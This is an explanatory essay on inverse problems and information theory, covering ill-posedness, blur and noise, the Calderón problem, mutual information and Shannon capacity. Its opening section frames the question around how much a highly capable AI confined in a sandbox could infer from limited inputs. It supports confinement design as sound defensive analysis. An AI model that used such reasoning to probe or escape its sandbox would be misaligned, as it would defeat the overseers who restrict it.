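# Can greater intelligence recover what limited sensors fail to record?

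## The question and the terms it needs

An inverse problem is the task of working out causes from their measured effects. A hospital scanner measures how strongly X-rays emerge from a body, and a computer uses those measurements to reconstruct a picture of the organs inside. Geologists record earthquake waves at the surface and infer the layers of rock below. An instrument records only part of what happens, because it is slow, blurred or noisy, or because it responds to one quantity and not another. A better reasoner can recover some of the missing information, but no possible reasoner can recover the rest. The question is which information is recoverable, and whether greater intelligence can change that.

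This question matters for confining AI systems. Developers run some of them in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to limit what a program can reach, learn and send. The program still has some inputs, such as a clock or a few files, and the designer must judge what a very capable program could infer from them. Restricting the inputs achieves little if enough intelligence can infer almost anything from almost any reading. But if the readings limit what any program can infer, the designer can rely on that limit without knowing how capable the program is. Writers on AI dispute how much a superintelligence could infer from a few images. The same question arises for any thermometer or camera, and much of the mathematics is a century old.

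### From the world to the reading

The *forward model* is the rule by which the state of the world produces the sensor reading:

y = F(x) + e

Here x is the state of the world, F is what the sensor does to it, e is noise and y is the reading. The *inverse problem* is to work back from y to x. Almasy (2007), in *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics*, points out that going forward from x to y very often loses information. For instance, the wave that scatters off a rough obstacle is smooth. Almasy traces the typical difficulty of inverse problems to the need to recover this lost information.

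Noise can make different states of the world produce the same sensor reading. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (Bednarski and Roith, 2025) assumes that the noise never exceeds a fixed size δ. Then two states whose noise-free readings are more than 2δ apart cannot produce the same reading, so a reasoner who knows F can tell them apart. If the noise-free readings are closer than that, the two states can produce the same reading.

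Engineers more often treat noise as a random fluctuation and compare powers. The *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. The *noise floor* is the level below which nobody can tell a signal from the sensor's random fluctuations in the observing time available. Observing time matters because averaging can reduce noise. If the signal holds steady and the fluctuations are independent from one reading to the next, averaging N readings divides the noise power by N. A signal with a hundredth of the noise's power has an SNR of 0.01 in a single reading and 100 after averaging 10,000 readings. This kind of averaging can't be used for a brief event that happens only once.

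*Bandwidth* is the range of frequencies that a channel passes. A traditional telephone line passes roughly 300 to 3,400 cycles per second, so a whistle at 10,000 cycles per second does not reach the listener. People often use the same word for a rate in bits per second, which is properly called capacity.

### Hadamard's three conditions

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard asked what makes a mathematical problem a sensible one to pose. In the modern form of the answer, a problem is *well-posed* if it meets three conditions:

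- a solution exists
- the solution is unique
- the solution depends continuously on the data, so that a small enough change in the data makes only a small change in the solution.

A problem is *ill-posed* if it fails any of these conditions. The list took some decades to settle. According to Almasy, Hadamard required only existence and uniqueness in his 1902 paper and stressed continuity in later work, and Richard Courant was the first to state all three conditions together.

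Navigation offers an everyday example of a failure of existence. Navigators used to take the bearing of a lighthouse or radio beacon and draw a line from it across the chart. Two such lines usually cross at a point, but a third, added as a check, normally misses that point because every bearing is slightly wrong. The three lines then form a small triangle, called a cocked hat, and no position on the chart agrees with all three bearings, even though the ship has a true position. Bárány, Steiger and Toledo (2020), in *The cocked hat*, prove that the triangle contains the ship with a probability of only one in four, provided that the errors are independent, each bearing is equally likely to err to the left or the right, and every pair of lines is certain to cross. Failures of existence are usually the easiest to deal with. In this case, the navigator looks for the position that fits the bearings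 best instead of one that fits them exactly.

Light from a clear sky provides an example of a failure of uniqueness. Skylight is a mixture of all the colours of the rainbow, with more energy at short wavelengths. Weiss and Springer (2026), in *What Color is the Sky?*, calculate that white light combined with pure blue light of about 480 nanometres excites the cones, the three types of colour receptor in the human eye, in exactly the same way as skylight, though the two lights are physically very different. A viewer who has only the signals from the cones cannot work out which light is there, however much the viewer knows about optics.

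Stability fails when the navigator picks landmarks whose bearing lines cross at a small angle, because a slight error in either line then moves the crossing point a long way. If one line is off by 100 metres, the estimated position moves by about 130 metres at a crossing angle of 50 degrees, and by more than 1.1 kilometres at 5 degrees. Bárány and colleagues report that instructors taught navigators to avoid angles below about 50 degrees for this reason.

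The same thing happens when someone calculates speed from a record of position. Bednarski and Roith add a small ripple of fixed size to such a record and show that the error in the rate of change grows in proportion to the ripple's frequency. A tremor of one millimetre at one cycle per second produces a speed error of up to about 6 millimetres per second, and at 1,000 cycles per second the error can reach about 6 metres per second. In the mathematical problem the frequency has no upper limit, so the error has no upper limit either.

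In his 1911 lectures, published as *Four Lectures on Mathematics* (1915), Hadamard wrote that problems of this kind "can have no meaning in their applications". Researchers later became more accepting of them because so many useful problems turned out to be ill-posed. Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025), in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems*, observe that continuity is the first condition to fail in many practical linear problems, and that uniqueness often fails too when the instrument takes too few measurements. The standard remedy is regularization, which adds an assumption about what solutions are like.

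### A sensor that reports a sum

A sensor might measure two numbers, a and b, and report only their sum. If it reads 10, the numbers may be 3 and 7, 4 and 6, or −90 and 100. All of these pairs produce exactly the same reading, so no reasoning from the reading alone can determine which pair produced it. A faster computer would not help, and neither would measuring for longer, since this sensor has no noise to average away.

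Now suppose someone knows from another source that one of the numbers is 3. The other must then be 7. Weaker knowledge only narrows the choice. If both numbers are known to be positive whole numbers, five pairs remain, from 1 and 9 to 5 and 5.

Outside knowledge of this kind is a *prior*, which is what the reasoner holds about the world before seeing the reading, expressed as probabilities. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for combining the prior with the reading:

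p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

The probability of a state x, given the reading y, is proportional to the prior probability of x multiplied by the probability that x would produce y. Schönlieb and Shumaylov explain that the forward model and the noise statistics determine the second factor. In the example, 3 and 7 would produce a reading of 10 with certainty, and so would 4 and 6. This probability is the same for both pairs, so the reading doesn't change the odds between them. For example, someone who thought 3 and 7 twice as likely as 4 and 6 before the reading would still think so afterwards.

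The sensor therefore provides no check on a prior that favors one of these pairs over another. A person who wrongly believes that one of the numbers is 4 will conclude that they are 4 and 6, and repeating the reading will not expose the mistake.

The sum is an example of a linear sensor, one whose response to two inputs together equals its responses to each added together. The *null space* of a linear sensor is the set of changes in the world that leave its reading unchanged. For the sum, this set consists of every change that adds an amount to a and subtracts the same amount from b.

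In *Ambiguity, Invisibility, and Negativity*, the physicist Frank Wilczek (2023) considers a more tangible case, that of bodies fixed inside identical opaque shells. The motion of a rigid body under given forces depends only on its total mass, centre of mass and inertia tensor, a small table of numbers that describes how the mass is spread around the centre. Different arrangements of mass can have the same values for all three, so an observer who can only push and spin the shells cannot tell those bodies apart.

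Nonlinear sensors can have blind spots too. In coherent diffraction imaging, a method for imaging very small objects, the detector records the intensity of a wave scattered by a sample. Bednarski and Roith note that sliding the sample sideways leaves the recorded pattern unchanged, so no one can determine the sample's exact position from the pattern.

### Greater intelligence and new readings

*Greater intelligence* here means better algorithms, more computation or better prior knowledge, applied to the same sensor readings. Taking a longer exposure, moving the camera or opening Wilczek's shells doesn't count, because each produces new readings. X-raying a sealed shell may well reveal what is inside, but the machine supplies the missing information.

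Colour vision shows that a change of sensor can reveal differences that were invisible before. Wilczek describes a test with four lamps of adjustable brightness. For a person with the usual three types of cone, one pattern of turning some lamps up and others down makes no visible difference. People with a variant form of one cone have a different invisible pattern, so they can see some changes that a person with normal vision cannot, even though they are usually called colour blind. Weiss and Springer find that what an animal sees also depends on its receptors when species are compared. In a calculation that models every animal's receptors with one standard template, the single wavelength that matches the sky when mixed with white light is 467 nanometres for humans and 395 for honeybees. A bee does not need greater intelligence to notice a difference that humans cannot see.

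Prior knowledge is harder to classify as either intelligence or sensing, because all of it came from earlier input, such as a textbook, a lifetime of looking at things or, for an AI system, its training data. It counts as part of intelligence because the reasoner already has it and doesn't get it from the present sensor. It can be powerful. Li (2026), in *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences*, argues that physical laws such as the conservation of mass and energy narrow the range of possible states, which makes problems in physics better behaved than those in social science. A program that has learned those laws can still use them in any sandbox.

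An intelligent system is also likely to be good at choosing which readings to collect, if it has the choice. How much this helps depends on the system's freedom to look around, which a sandbox restricts. Confusing this skill with skill at interpreting a fixed reading would make confinement look either easier or harder than it is.

### Three cases of missing information

In the simplest case, the information is absent from the reading, as with the sum sensor and the sealed shells. Greater intelligence can still reach the right answer, but only by relying on a prior to choose among the states that fit the reading.

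Information may instead be present but too faint to use without a prior. Suppose a second sensor joins the first. If it also reports a + b, it adds nothing. When both sensors read 10, there are still infinitely many solutions, and when a little noise makes one read 10.1, there are none. Hadamard described this pattern for systems of equations in general. If the second sensor instead reports a + 1.01b and reads 10.07, the two readings have exactly one solution, a = 3 and b = 7. But this solution is very sensitive to small errors, and if the second reading slips to 10.08, it becomes a = 2 and b = 8.

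Li draws the distinction in terms of the matrix of coefficients. A singular matrix, such as the one for two identical sensors, leaves infinitely many solutions or none. An ill-conditioned matrix has a single solution but can magnify errors enormously. The relative error in the solution is at most the matrix's *condition number* times the relative error in the data. For the pair of sensors above, the condition number is about 400, so an error of 0.07 per cent in the readings could grow to 28 per cent in the answer. This system still meets all of Hadamard's conditions, because a small enough error in the readings gives a small error in the answer, but real sensors may not be that accurate.

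With a prior, such a reading can still determine the numbers. Suppose the first sensor is exact and the second can be wrong by up to 0.015 in either direction. From the readings alone, b could be anything between 5.5 and 8.5. If we also know that one of the numbers is 3, b must be either 3 or 7, and only 7 falls in the range. The second reading is needed because the sum alone doesn't show which number is 3. The readings also provide some check on the prior. If one of the numbers were 1, the second sensor would read within 0.015 of 10.01 or 10.09, so a reading of 10.07 rules that out.

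The remaining case is information that is present but hard to compute. If the sum sensor instead reported the product of two prime numbers, a reading of 8,633 would determine that they were 89 and 97, because every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. Finding them by hand takes a few minutes of trial division. If the primes had 300 digits each, the reading would still determine them, but trial division would take any computer longer than the age of the universe. In such cases, better algorithms and more computation can make it possible to find the two numbers without more information about them.

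Experiments alone do not easily separate these cases. When an algorithm fails to recover something from a reading, the information may be absent, or the algorithm may lack the right prior or enough computing time. When it succeeds, part of the answer may have come from the prior. To show that information is absent for every possible reasoner, one has to find two states of the world that produce the same reading under the forward model.

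## Why blurred detail is lost below the noise

Noise can hide the difference between two states of the world whose noise-free readings are similar. Blur creates many such pairs because it weakens fine detail more than coarse detail. How much detail anyone can recover depends on how fast this weakening grows as the detail gets finer.

### Singular values

For a linear sensor there is a standard way to measure the weakening. Any state of the world breaks down into independent patterns, chosen so that the sensor turns each one into a separate pattern in the reading and multiplies its size by a fixed number. These numbers are the sensor's *singular values*. If the world contains an amount xₙ of pattern n, the matching part of the reading is

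yₙ = σₙxₙ + eₙ

where σₙ is the singular value and eₙ is the noise in that part of the reading. To recover xₙ, one divides by σₙ:

yₙ/σₙ = xₙ + eₙ/σₙ

Dividing by σₙ restores the pattern to its original size, but it also enlarges the noise by the same factor. If the sensor shrinks a pattern to a thousandth of its size, the division makes the noise in that pattern a thousand times larger.

The pair of sensors that report a + b and a + 1.01b has two such patterns. The readings change a lot when a and b rise together by nearly equal amounts, and the singular value for this pattern is about 2. The readings hardly change when one rises and the other falls by about as much, and the singular value is about 0.005. Recovering the difference between a and b therefore means dividing by 0.005, which multiplies the noise by about 200. The ratio of the two singular values is the condition number of about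 400. A pattern whose singular value is exactly zero belongs to the null space and cannot be recovered by division.

Two sensors have only two singular values, and the smaller one limits how much reconstruction can amplify the noise. A photograph or a temperature profile contains infinitely many patterns, each finer than the last, and blur usually makes their singular values fall towards zero. Reconstruction can then amplify the noise without limit, so Hadamard's continuity condition fails.

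### Mild and severe blurring

Mathematicians grade these problems by how fast the nth singular value falls as n grows. A problem is mildly ill-posed if the value falls no faster than some power of 1/n, and severely ill-posed if it falls faster than any such power, usually exponentially. According to the lecture notes *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020), one can't generally expect more than a very rough approximation to the solution of an exponentially ill-posed problem.

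Working out speed from a record of position is a mild case. For a record of length one, the singular values derived in the notes are σₙ = 2/((2n − 1)π), so pattern 100 comes through about 1/200 as strongly as pattern 1.

X-ray tomography with a full set of rays is another mild case. Each reading adds up the density along one line through the body, and this averaging weakens a pattern only in proportion to the square root of its fineness. A pattern 100 times finer comes through about a tenth as strongly. But *On instability mechanisms for inverse problems* (Koch, Rüland and Salo, 2021) points out that the problem can become severe if some rays are missing. The edge of a bone leaves a sharp mark only in the rays that run along it. If the scanner can't send rays in that direction, the other readings contain only a very smooth trace of the edge.

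### Heat in a rod

The spread of heat is a standard example of severe blurring. Suppose the temperature varies along a thin rod of length π whose ends stay at zero degrees. Someone measures the whole profile at a later time t and wants to work out the starting profile. Mathematicians call this task the backward heat equation.

Pattern n is the wave sin(nx), which divides the rod into n equal bands that are alternately warm and cool. As heat flows between neighbouring bands, the pattern shrinks by the factor exp(−n²t). The exponent contains n² because narrower bands have steeper temperature gradients and the heat has less far to travel. *Maximum a posteriori testing in statistical inverse problems* (2024) gives the equivalent factor for a rod of length one and calls the problem severely ill-posed because of it. For a copper rod 3.14 metres long that loses no heat through its sides, t = 0.1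 is about 15 minutes.

At t = 0.1, pattern 1 keeps 90 per cent of its starting strength, pattern 8 keeps 0.17 per cent and pattern 9 keeps 0.03 per cent. If the noise in each pattern is 0.1 per cent of its starting strength, pattern 8 is above the noise and pattern 9 is below it, so 8 patterns are recoverable. When the noise is a fraction δ of the starting strength, the number of recoverable patterns is √(ln(1/δ)/t), rounded down.

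The table shows how many patterns have a singular value at least as large as the noise, both for the rod and for the calculation of speed from position.

| Relative noise | Patterns recoverable from the rod at t = 0.1 | Patterns recoverable when working out speed from position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8 | 318 |
| 0.000001 | 11 | 318,310 |
| 10⁻¹² | 16 | about 318 billion |

Cutting a sensor's noise to a thousandth recovers a thousand times as many patterns in the speed calculation, but only three more in the copper rod, where the finest recoverable band narrows from 39 centimetres to 29. Averaging independent readings of the same profile divides the noise power by the number of readings, so reducing the size of the noise a thousandfold takes a million readings. Reducing it from 0.001 to 10⁻¹² would take 10¹⁸ readings.

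Trying to recover pattern 12 from readings with noise of 0.001 would multiply that noise by 1.8 million, producing an error about 1,800 times as large as the original pattern. A sensible algorithm leaves such patterns out or damps them, as Tikhonov regularization does, but neither step recovers them.

### The Calderón problem

In 1980 the Argentine mathematician Alberto Calderón asked whether electrical measurements at the surface of a body determine the conductivity at every point inside it. Electrical impedance tomography is the medical version of this problem. Technicians attach electrodes to a patient's skin, apply voltages and record the currents that result. If γ is the conductivity and u the voltage, then inside the body

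∇·(γ∇u) = 0

which means that current neither appears nor disappears there. Each pattern of voltage on the surface produces a pattern of current through the surface. The complete rule that connects them, written Λ, plays the part of the reading.

With exact measurements, the answer to Calderón's question is usually yes. Abraham and Nickl (2019), in *On statistical Calderón problems*, credit the landmark proofs to Sylvester and Uhlmann for three or more dimensions and to Nachman for two. In three dimensions, the conductivity must not be too irregular. Sarieddine and Jimenez (2026), in *Singular Value Counts and Metric Entropy in Calderón's Inverse Conductivity Problem*, cite a recent construction of two different conductivities in a ball that have exactly the same Λ, so surface measurements cannot distinguish them.

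In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a uniqueness theorem for smooth materials that conduct better in some directions than in others, as muscle does. In such materials, surface measurements can determine the interior only up to certain distortions that leave the surface fixed. Cârstea and Oksanen (2026), in *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem*, then proved a special case, for a three-dimensional ball, in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. Both results assume exact data, but measurements from real electrodes contain noise.

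Noise matters here because fine voltage patterns fade quickly below the surface. In a uniform material with a flat surface, a voltage pattern that repeats every centimetre falls to 0.2 per cent of its surface strength at a depth of one centimetre. If an object at that depth disturbs the pattern, the disturbance fades by the same factor again on its way back to the surface, leaving only about 3.5 parts in a million at the electrodes.

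### Logarithmic stability

Giovanni Alessandrini proved in 1988 that the Calderón problem does have some stability, but of a very weak kind. His estimate applies to a quantity q, called the potential, into which one can convert a sufficiently smooth conductivity. Koch and colleagues state it for two potentials that both stay below a fixed bound. If the surface measurements differ by a small amount ‖Λ₁ − Λ₂‖, then

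‖q₁ − q₂‖ ≤ C |log ‖Λ₁ − Λ₂‖|^(−2/(n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions and C is a constant that depends on the body and the bound. The left side measures the difference between the potentials in a way that gives fine detail little weight, so the estimate is weak even for a lenient measure of error.

In three dimensions the exponent is −2/5. If the difference between the measurements falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, its logarithm doubles, so the bound on the error falls by only 24 per cent. To halve the bound, the difference would have to fall from 10⁻³ to about 10⁻¹⁷.

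In 2001 Niculae Mandache proved that the logarithm in this estimate can't be replaced with anything essentially better, so even a cleverer method of proof could not do much better. Inside a ball, for any small ε, there are two smooth potentials that differ by ε somewhere but whose surface measurements differ by at most exp(−Cε^(−a)), where C and a are positive constants. If both constants were 1, potentials that differed by 0.05 would have measurements that differed by at most about two parts in a billion. There is still some room to improve the exponent on the logarithm, because Alessandrini's and Mandache's values don't match.

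### The counting argument

Mandache showed that there are more different potentials than distinguishable readings, so at least two different potentials must give readings that can't be told apart. This proves that such a pair exists without constructing it.

Suppose a body is divided into 20 cells, each of which conducts either normally or slightly better than normal. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible bodies. If all their readings fall into 1,000 groups, and noise makes the readings within each group indistinguishable, then at least one group contains the readings of 1,049 or more different bodies.

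The general argument, in the form that Koch and colleagues give it, has four steps:

1. Take a noise level δ, and cover all the readings that the objects could produce with balls of radius δ. Any two readings in the same ball differ by at most 2δ.
2. Find a collection of objects in which every two differ by at least ε, and choose ε small enough that there are more objects than balls.
3. Two of these objects must then have readings in the same ball.
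4. Noise of size δ can move both readings to the centre of the ball. Anyone who receives that central reading and has to name one object will be wrong by at least ε/2 in one of the two cases.

The entropy of the set of readings is the logarithm of the number of balls, and the capacity of the set of objects is the logarithm of the number of separated objects. This capacity is different from that of a communication channel. The strength of the conclusion depends on how fast the numbers of balls and separated objects grow.

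Suppose the class contains every three-dimensional object whose first m derivatives stay below a fixed bound. To count these objects, divide the inside of the body into cells, and in each cell either add a smooth bump of height ε or leave the material unchanged. Narrower bumps have steeper sides, so the bound on the derivatives requires each bump to be at least about ε^(1/m) wide, which leaves room for about ε^(−3/m) cells. Each cell has two options, so the number of objects is 2 raised to the number of cells.

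The number of distinguishable readings grows much more slowly. Mandache proved that in a ball the relevant part of the response falls exponentially as the surface patterns get finer. At noise δ, only patterns up to a fineness L matter, and L is proportional to log(1/δ). The surface of a ball has about L² such patterns. One can apply a voltage in any of these patterns and measure the current in any of them, which gives about L⁴ combinations. Recording each result to within the noise takes about L digits, so about L⁵ digits are enough to describe any reading.

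When the two counts are equal, ε is roughly (log(1/δ))^(−5m/3). Objects can differ by about this much and still give readings that differ by no more than the noise. As the noise falls, these hidden differences shrink more slowly than any power of the noise. They shrink faster for smoother objects, which have a larger m, so the limit is less severe in practice than "logarithmic" may suggest.

Sarieddine and Jimenez have since made the counts more precise for conductivities that vary only in a region away from the surface. When the conductivity is nearly uniform, the number of patterns with singular values above ε is of order (log(1/ε))^d in d dimensions. In three dimensions, doubling the number of accurate digits in the measurements multiplies the number of recoverable patterns by about eight, which makes the finest recoverable detail about half as wide. For the full nonlinear problem, in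 which the changes need not be small, they bound the logarithm of the number of distinguishable readings. In two dimensions, their upper and lower bounds are both of order (log(1/ε))³.

### Rough materials and irregular shapes

Mandache wrote down the surface patterns explicitly, so his proof relied on the symmetry of a ball and on a simple background material. This left open whether the instability occurs only in such simple cases. A rough material might smooth the voltages less and let more detail reach the surface.

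Koch and colleagues showed that it does not help. They kept the counting argument but replaced the explicit patterns with general properties of the forward model. They first considered bodies of general shape whose surface and background material are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. For these bodies, the forward model smooths its input so strongly that the singular values fall exponentially, and logarithmic stability is again the best possible.

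Koch and colleagues then drop the requirement of smoothness. The body may have corners and edges, and its conductivity may jump from place to place, as long as it stays between fixed positive limits. Each step of the argument now yields only a little smoothing, but repeating the step many times compounds these gains into the same exponential fall. In three dimensions, they find pairs of potentials that differ by at least ε while their surface measurements differ by at most exp(−Cε^(−3/(7s))), where s measures how smooth the potentials are. They conclude that instability comes from strong compression of the data, and that high smoothness is only one way to produce it.

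### The worst case and the class of objects

These theorems concern the worst case over a stated class of objects, so an algorithm may do much better on a particular object. Coarse features are also easier to recover than you would expect from the worst-case figure, just as the first few patterns in the rod remain well above the noise.

But the worst case is not necessarily rare. In the example with 20 cells, at most 999 of the 1,048,576 bodies can have a group to themselves, so more than 99.9 per cent share a group with at least one other body. A better reason to doubt that the limit matters in practice is that real bodies may not look like random arrangements of small bumps. A chest, for example, contains a heart and two lungs in roughly known places.

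If someone knows enough of this structure, the error falls much faster as measurements accumulate. *A Bernstein–von-Mises theorem for the Calderón problem with piecewise constant conductivities* (Bohr, 2022) studies a body divided into a fixed number of regions with known boundaries, each with a single unknown conductivity. The experimenter repeatedly picks an electrode at random, applies a voltage there and records the noisy currents at all the electrodes. After N repetitions, the error is of order N^(−1/2). Without the known regions, it falls only like a power of 1/log N. When N rises from 10,000 to a million, an error of order N^(−1/2) falls by 90%, while an error of order 1/log N falls by only a third.

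The improvement depends on having few regions. Bohr notes that in severely ill-posed problems the constants that relate errors in the data to errors in the answer typically grow exponentially with the number of unknowns. *Lipschitz stability of an inverse boundary value problem* (2012) demonstrates this growth for a closely related problem, using Mandache's count of readings. The constants grow because finer divisions of the body again allow a large number of different objects. If each extra region doubled the constant, for example, ten extra regions would make the possible error about a thousand times larger. The improvement also assumes that the boundaries between regions are known. If they are in the wrong place, more repetitions will not make the error shrink to zero.

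### Better algorithms

The counting argument holds however the answer is computed. Two different objects can produce the same noisy reading, and an algorithm that receives the same input gives the same output, so more computation can't tell the objects apart.

*Regularization of Inverse Problems* contains a general version of this limit for linear sensors. For a given class of objects, no regularization method can have a worst-case error smaller than the size of the largest object whose noise-free reading is no larger than the noise. The reason is simplest when the class also contains the negative of each object. A reading of zero could then come from the largest such object or from its negative, and any estimate would be wrong by at least that object's size for one of the two.

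In a mild problem, the error can fall much faster as the noise is reduced. Suppose someone is calculating speed from position and knows a bound on the speed's second derivative, with suitable conditions at the ends. The notes show that the best possible worst-case error is then of order δ^(2/3), so a thousandfold cut in the noise δ can reduce the error a hundredfold. An algorithm that failed to achieve this rate would be worth improving.

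For the Calderón problem, Abraham and Nickl prove a limit on all measurable functions of the data, which include anything a computer program could calculate. The limit assumes ordinary random noise rather than the least favourable noise. For each such function, when the noise level ε is small enough, the class of conductivities they study contains one for which the error exceeds a fixed multiple of (log(1/ε))^(−δ′) with probability greater than one in four. Here δ′ is a constant that depends on the number of dimensions and the smoothness of the conductivity. They also construct an algorithm whose error falls like a power of 1/log(1/ε). A better algorithm might improve the exponent or the constants, but it could not make the error fall like a power of ε.

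Prior knowledge can do more, because it can narrow the class of possible objects. Someone who knows the boundaries of Bohr's regions has fewer objects to tell apart and can do better than the logarithmic rate. The theorems limit a reasoner who knows only that the object belongs to the original class.

### Better sensors

In a severe problem, the amount of recoverable detail grows slowly as the noise falls, as the table for the rod shows. Taking a reading with less blur is often more effective. With noise of 0.001, measuring the rod at t = 0.025 instead of t = 0.1 leaves 16 recoverable patterns. Recovering that many at t = 0.1 requires noise of about 10⁻¹².

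Waves can be used instead of steady currents to examine the inside of a body. Liimatainen, Salo and Trad (2026), in *Improved stability of low Fourier modes in inverse problems for potentials*, study waves of a single frequency. They assume that two potentials differ only in wave patterns up to some fineness M. If the frequency is high enough, the error in each of those patterns is at most a fixed multiple of the measurement error, and that multiple does not grow with M. In three dimensions, doubling M requires a frequency about 2.8 times as high. They also prove that at zero frequency, more patterns become recoverable as the measurements become more accurate, provided the difference between the potentials is sufficiently smooth.

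Measuring over a wider range of frequencies does not by itself remove the instability. *Exponential instability in the Gel'fand inverse problem on the energy intervals* (2010) proves that Mandache's kind of instability remains even with measurements at every energy within fixed intervals, where energy corresponds to the square of the frequency. By contrast, Koch and colleagues report that recovering a material's properties from surface measurements of how waves travel over time is often quite stable, provided that the material does not bend the waves so much that they refocus.

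## How many bits a sensor can deliver

The counting argument compares the number of distinguishable readings with the number of possible objects. Information theory makes the same comparison in bits, for any sensor whose noise statistics are known. A sensor with 1,000 distinguishable readings can deliver at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits per reading. Most such sensors deliver fewer, because some readings are more common than others.

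### Mutual information

The *entropy* of an unknown quantity X, written H(X), measures in bits how uncertain it is. For M equally likely values it is log₂ M. *Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which a reading Y reduces this uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average entropy that remains once someone has seen the reading. An equivalent formula uses the probabilities directly:

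I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

If the reading is independent of X, then p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y), every logarithm is zero, and the mutual information is zero.

Suppose someone rolls two dice and a sensor reports only their sum. There are 36 equally likely rolls, so the entropy is 5.17 bits. On average, the sum delivers 3.27 bits and leaves 1.90 bits of uncertainty. A sum of 12 determines both dice, while a sum of 7 leaves six possible rolls. The amount of information the sum delivers also depends on what the reasoner already knows. Someone who has seen the first die has only 2.58 bits of uncertainty left, and the sum removes all of it.

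### Processing a reading

Let Z be anything that an algorithm computes from the reading Y. The *data processing inequality* then holds:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The proof is short. One can split the information that Y and Z together give about X in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The second term on the left is the information Z adds about X once Y is known. It is zero because Z comes from Y alone, perhaps with random numbers independent of X. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y).

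*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) uses this step to obtain limits that hold for every algorithm, since I(X; Y) does not depend on the algorithm. Sharpening a photograph may make a number plate easier to read, but the sharpened picture contains no more information about the plate than the original file. The same limit applies inside an instrument. If a camera chip rounds each brightness to one of 256 levels, no later stage can have more information about the scene than the rounded values.

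The inequality still holds when a program has prior knowledge. A program that has learned what faces generally look like starts with less uncertainty about a new face, and H(X) already accounts for that knowledge. But if the program has another photograph of the same person, that photograph counts as a second reading.

### Shannon's capacity

A channel's *capacity* is the largest amount of mutual information per second that any choice of signal can achieve. The American mathematician Claude Shannon calculated it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) for a channel with bandwidth B, average signal power S and white thermal noise of power N, which has equal strength at every frequency in the band:

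C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, explains why a channel's capacity depends on its bandwidth. If a signal contains no frequencies above B, samples taken every 1/(2B) seconds determine it completely. The channel therefore carries 2B independent numbers per second, and noise limits each to ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits.

A sensor can still deliver information when the noise is stronger than the signal, but it does so more slowly. Suppose a sensor has a bandwidth of 10 hertz (cycles per second) and an SNR of 0.1, so the noise is ten times as powerful as the signal. It gives 20 independent readings per second, each worth at most 0.069 bits. That adds up to at most about 1.4 bits per second, or 119,000 bits a day, which is enough for several pages of plain text.

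Capacity is an upper limit, and a signal needs careful design to come near it. In Shannon's 1948 scheme, the sender and receiver agree on a long list of random, noise-like signals, one for each possible message. The receiver compares what arrives with every signal on the list and picks the closest. Errors become rare as the signals get longer, but the list gets longer too. For one-minute signals at 1.4 bits per second, the list would have more than 10²⁴ entries. Engineers have since found codes that come close to capacity and are quick to decode. The temperature of a room follows no such code, so a thermometer usually delivers much less than its capacity.

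The formula also assumes that the noise is white. Suppose that 99.5 per cent of the noise power in the 10-hertz band lies in the upper half. The overall SNR is still 0.1, but a signal confined to the lower half has an SNR of 20, and the capacity rises to about 22 bits per second, 16 times the figure for white noise. Using the formula to bound a channel's capacity therefore requires knowing how the noise is distributed across the band, as well as its total power.

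Without noise, even a sensor with a narrow bandwidth could deliver unlimited information. Shannon's 1949 paper describes packing two numbers into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.123 and 0.987 become 0.192837. Anyone who could read the result exactly would recover both, and the same method could pack any amount of information into one number. Noise prevents this by making all but the first few digits meaningless.

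### What repeated readings add

The sensor can deliver the 119,000 bits a day only if the signal keeps changing. If the quantity stays the same all day, each reading mostly repeats information from earlier ones.

Averaging n independent readings divides the typical error by √n, so a thermometer with a random error of 1 degree gives the temperature to about 0.1 degrees after 100 readings. For Gaussian noise, which follows the familiar bell curve, no cleverer formula improves on the plain average without a prior. Advani and Ganguli (2016), in *Statistical mechanics of high-dimensional inference*, give the general limit, known as the Cramér–Rao bound. For any estimate that is right on average,

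mean squared error ≥ 1/(nJ)

where J is the *Fisher information* of a single reading, a measure of how strongly a small change in the quantity alters the probabilities of the readings.

With other kinds of noise, a better formula can help. If the errors follow a two-sided exponential distribution, which produces large errors more often than Gaussian noise does, the median needs only half as many readings as the mean to reach the same accuracy. As the number of readings grows, the median's accuracy approaches the Cramér–Rao bound, so no further improvement of this kind is possible.

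A prior acts like extra readings. Advani and Ganguli prove that when n is large, the error of any estimate that uses a prior is at least 1/(nJ + J₀), where J₀ is the Fisher information of the prior. Someone who already knows the temperature to within about 0.1 degrees has the equivalent of 100 readings from the thermometer above. This knowledge helps a lot after ten readings but makes almost no difference after 10,000.

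A sensor that takes n readings of a constant quantity can deliver at most ½ log₂(1 + nS/N) bits about it. The slow sensor takes about 1.7 million readings in a day, which yield no more than 8.7 bits. Watching for ten days raises the limit to only 10.4 bits.

Averaging repeated readings does not reduce systematic error. Suppose the thermometer always reads too high or too low by the same unknown amount. It then reports the sum of the temperature and this offset, like the sum sensor described earlier, and repeated readings do not separate the two. If room temperatures typically vary by 5 degrees and offsets by 0.5, both with Gaussian distributions, the thermometer can never deliver more than about 3.3 bits about the temperature. Shannon noted in a 1949 paper that a fixed distortion can in principle be undone by applying the inverse operation, but that requires knowing the distortion. Someone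 who doesn't know the offset has to calibrate the thermometer, which means taking a new kind of reading.

Slow drift causes a milder version of the same problem. If the offset changes over about an hour, 1,000 readings taken within one minute share nearly the same error.

### From bits to correct guesses

Suppose M hypotheses are equally likely, and a reasoner names one of them after seeing a reading that delivers I bits. *Fano's inequality* limits how often the guess can be right:

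P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M

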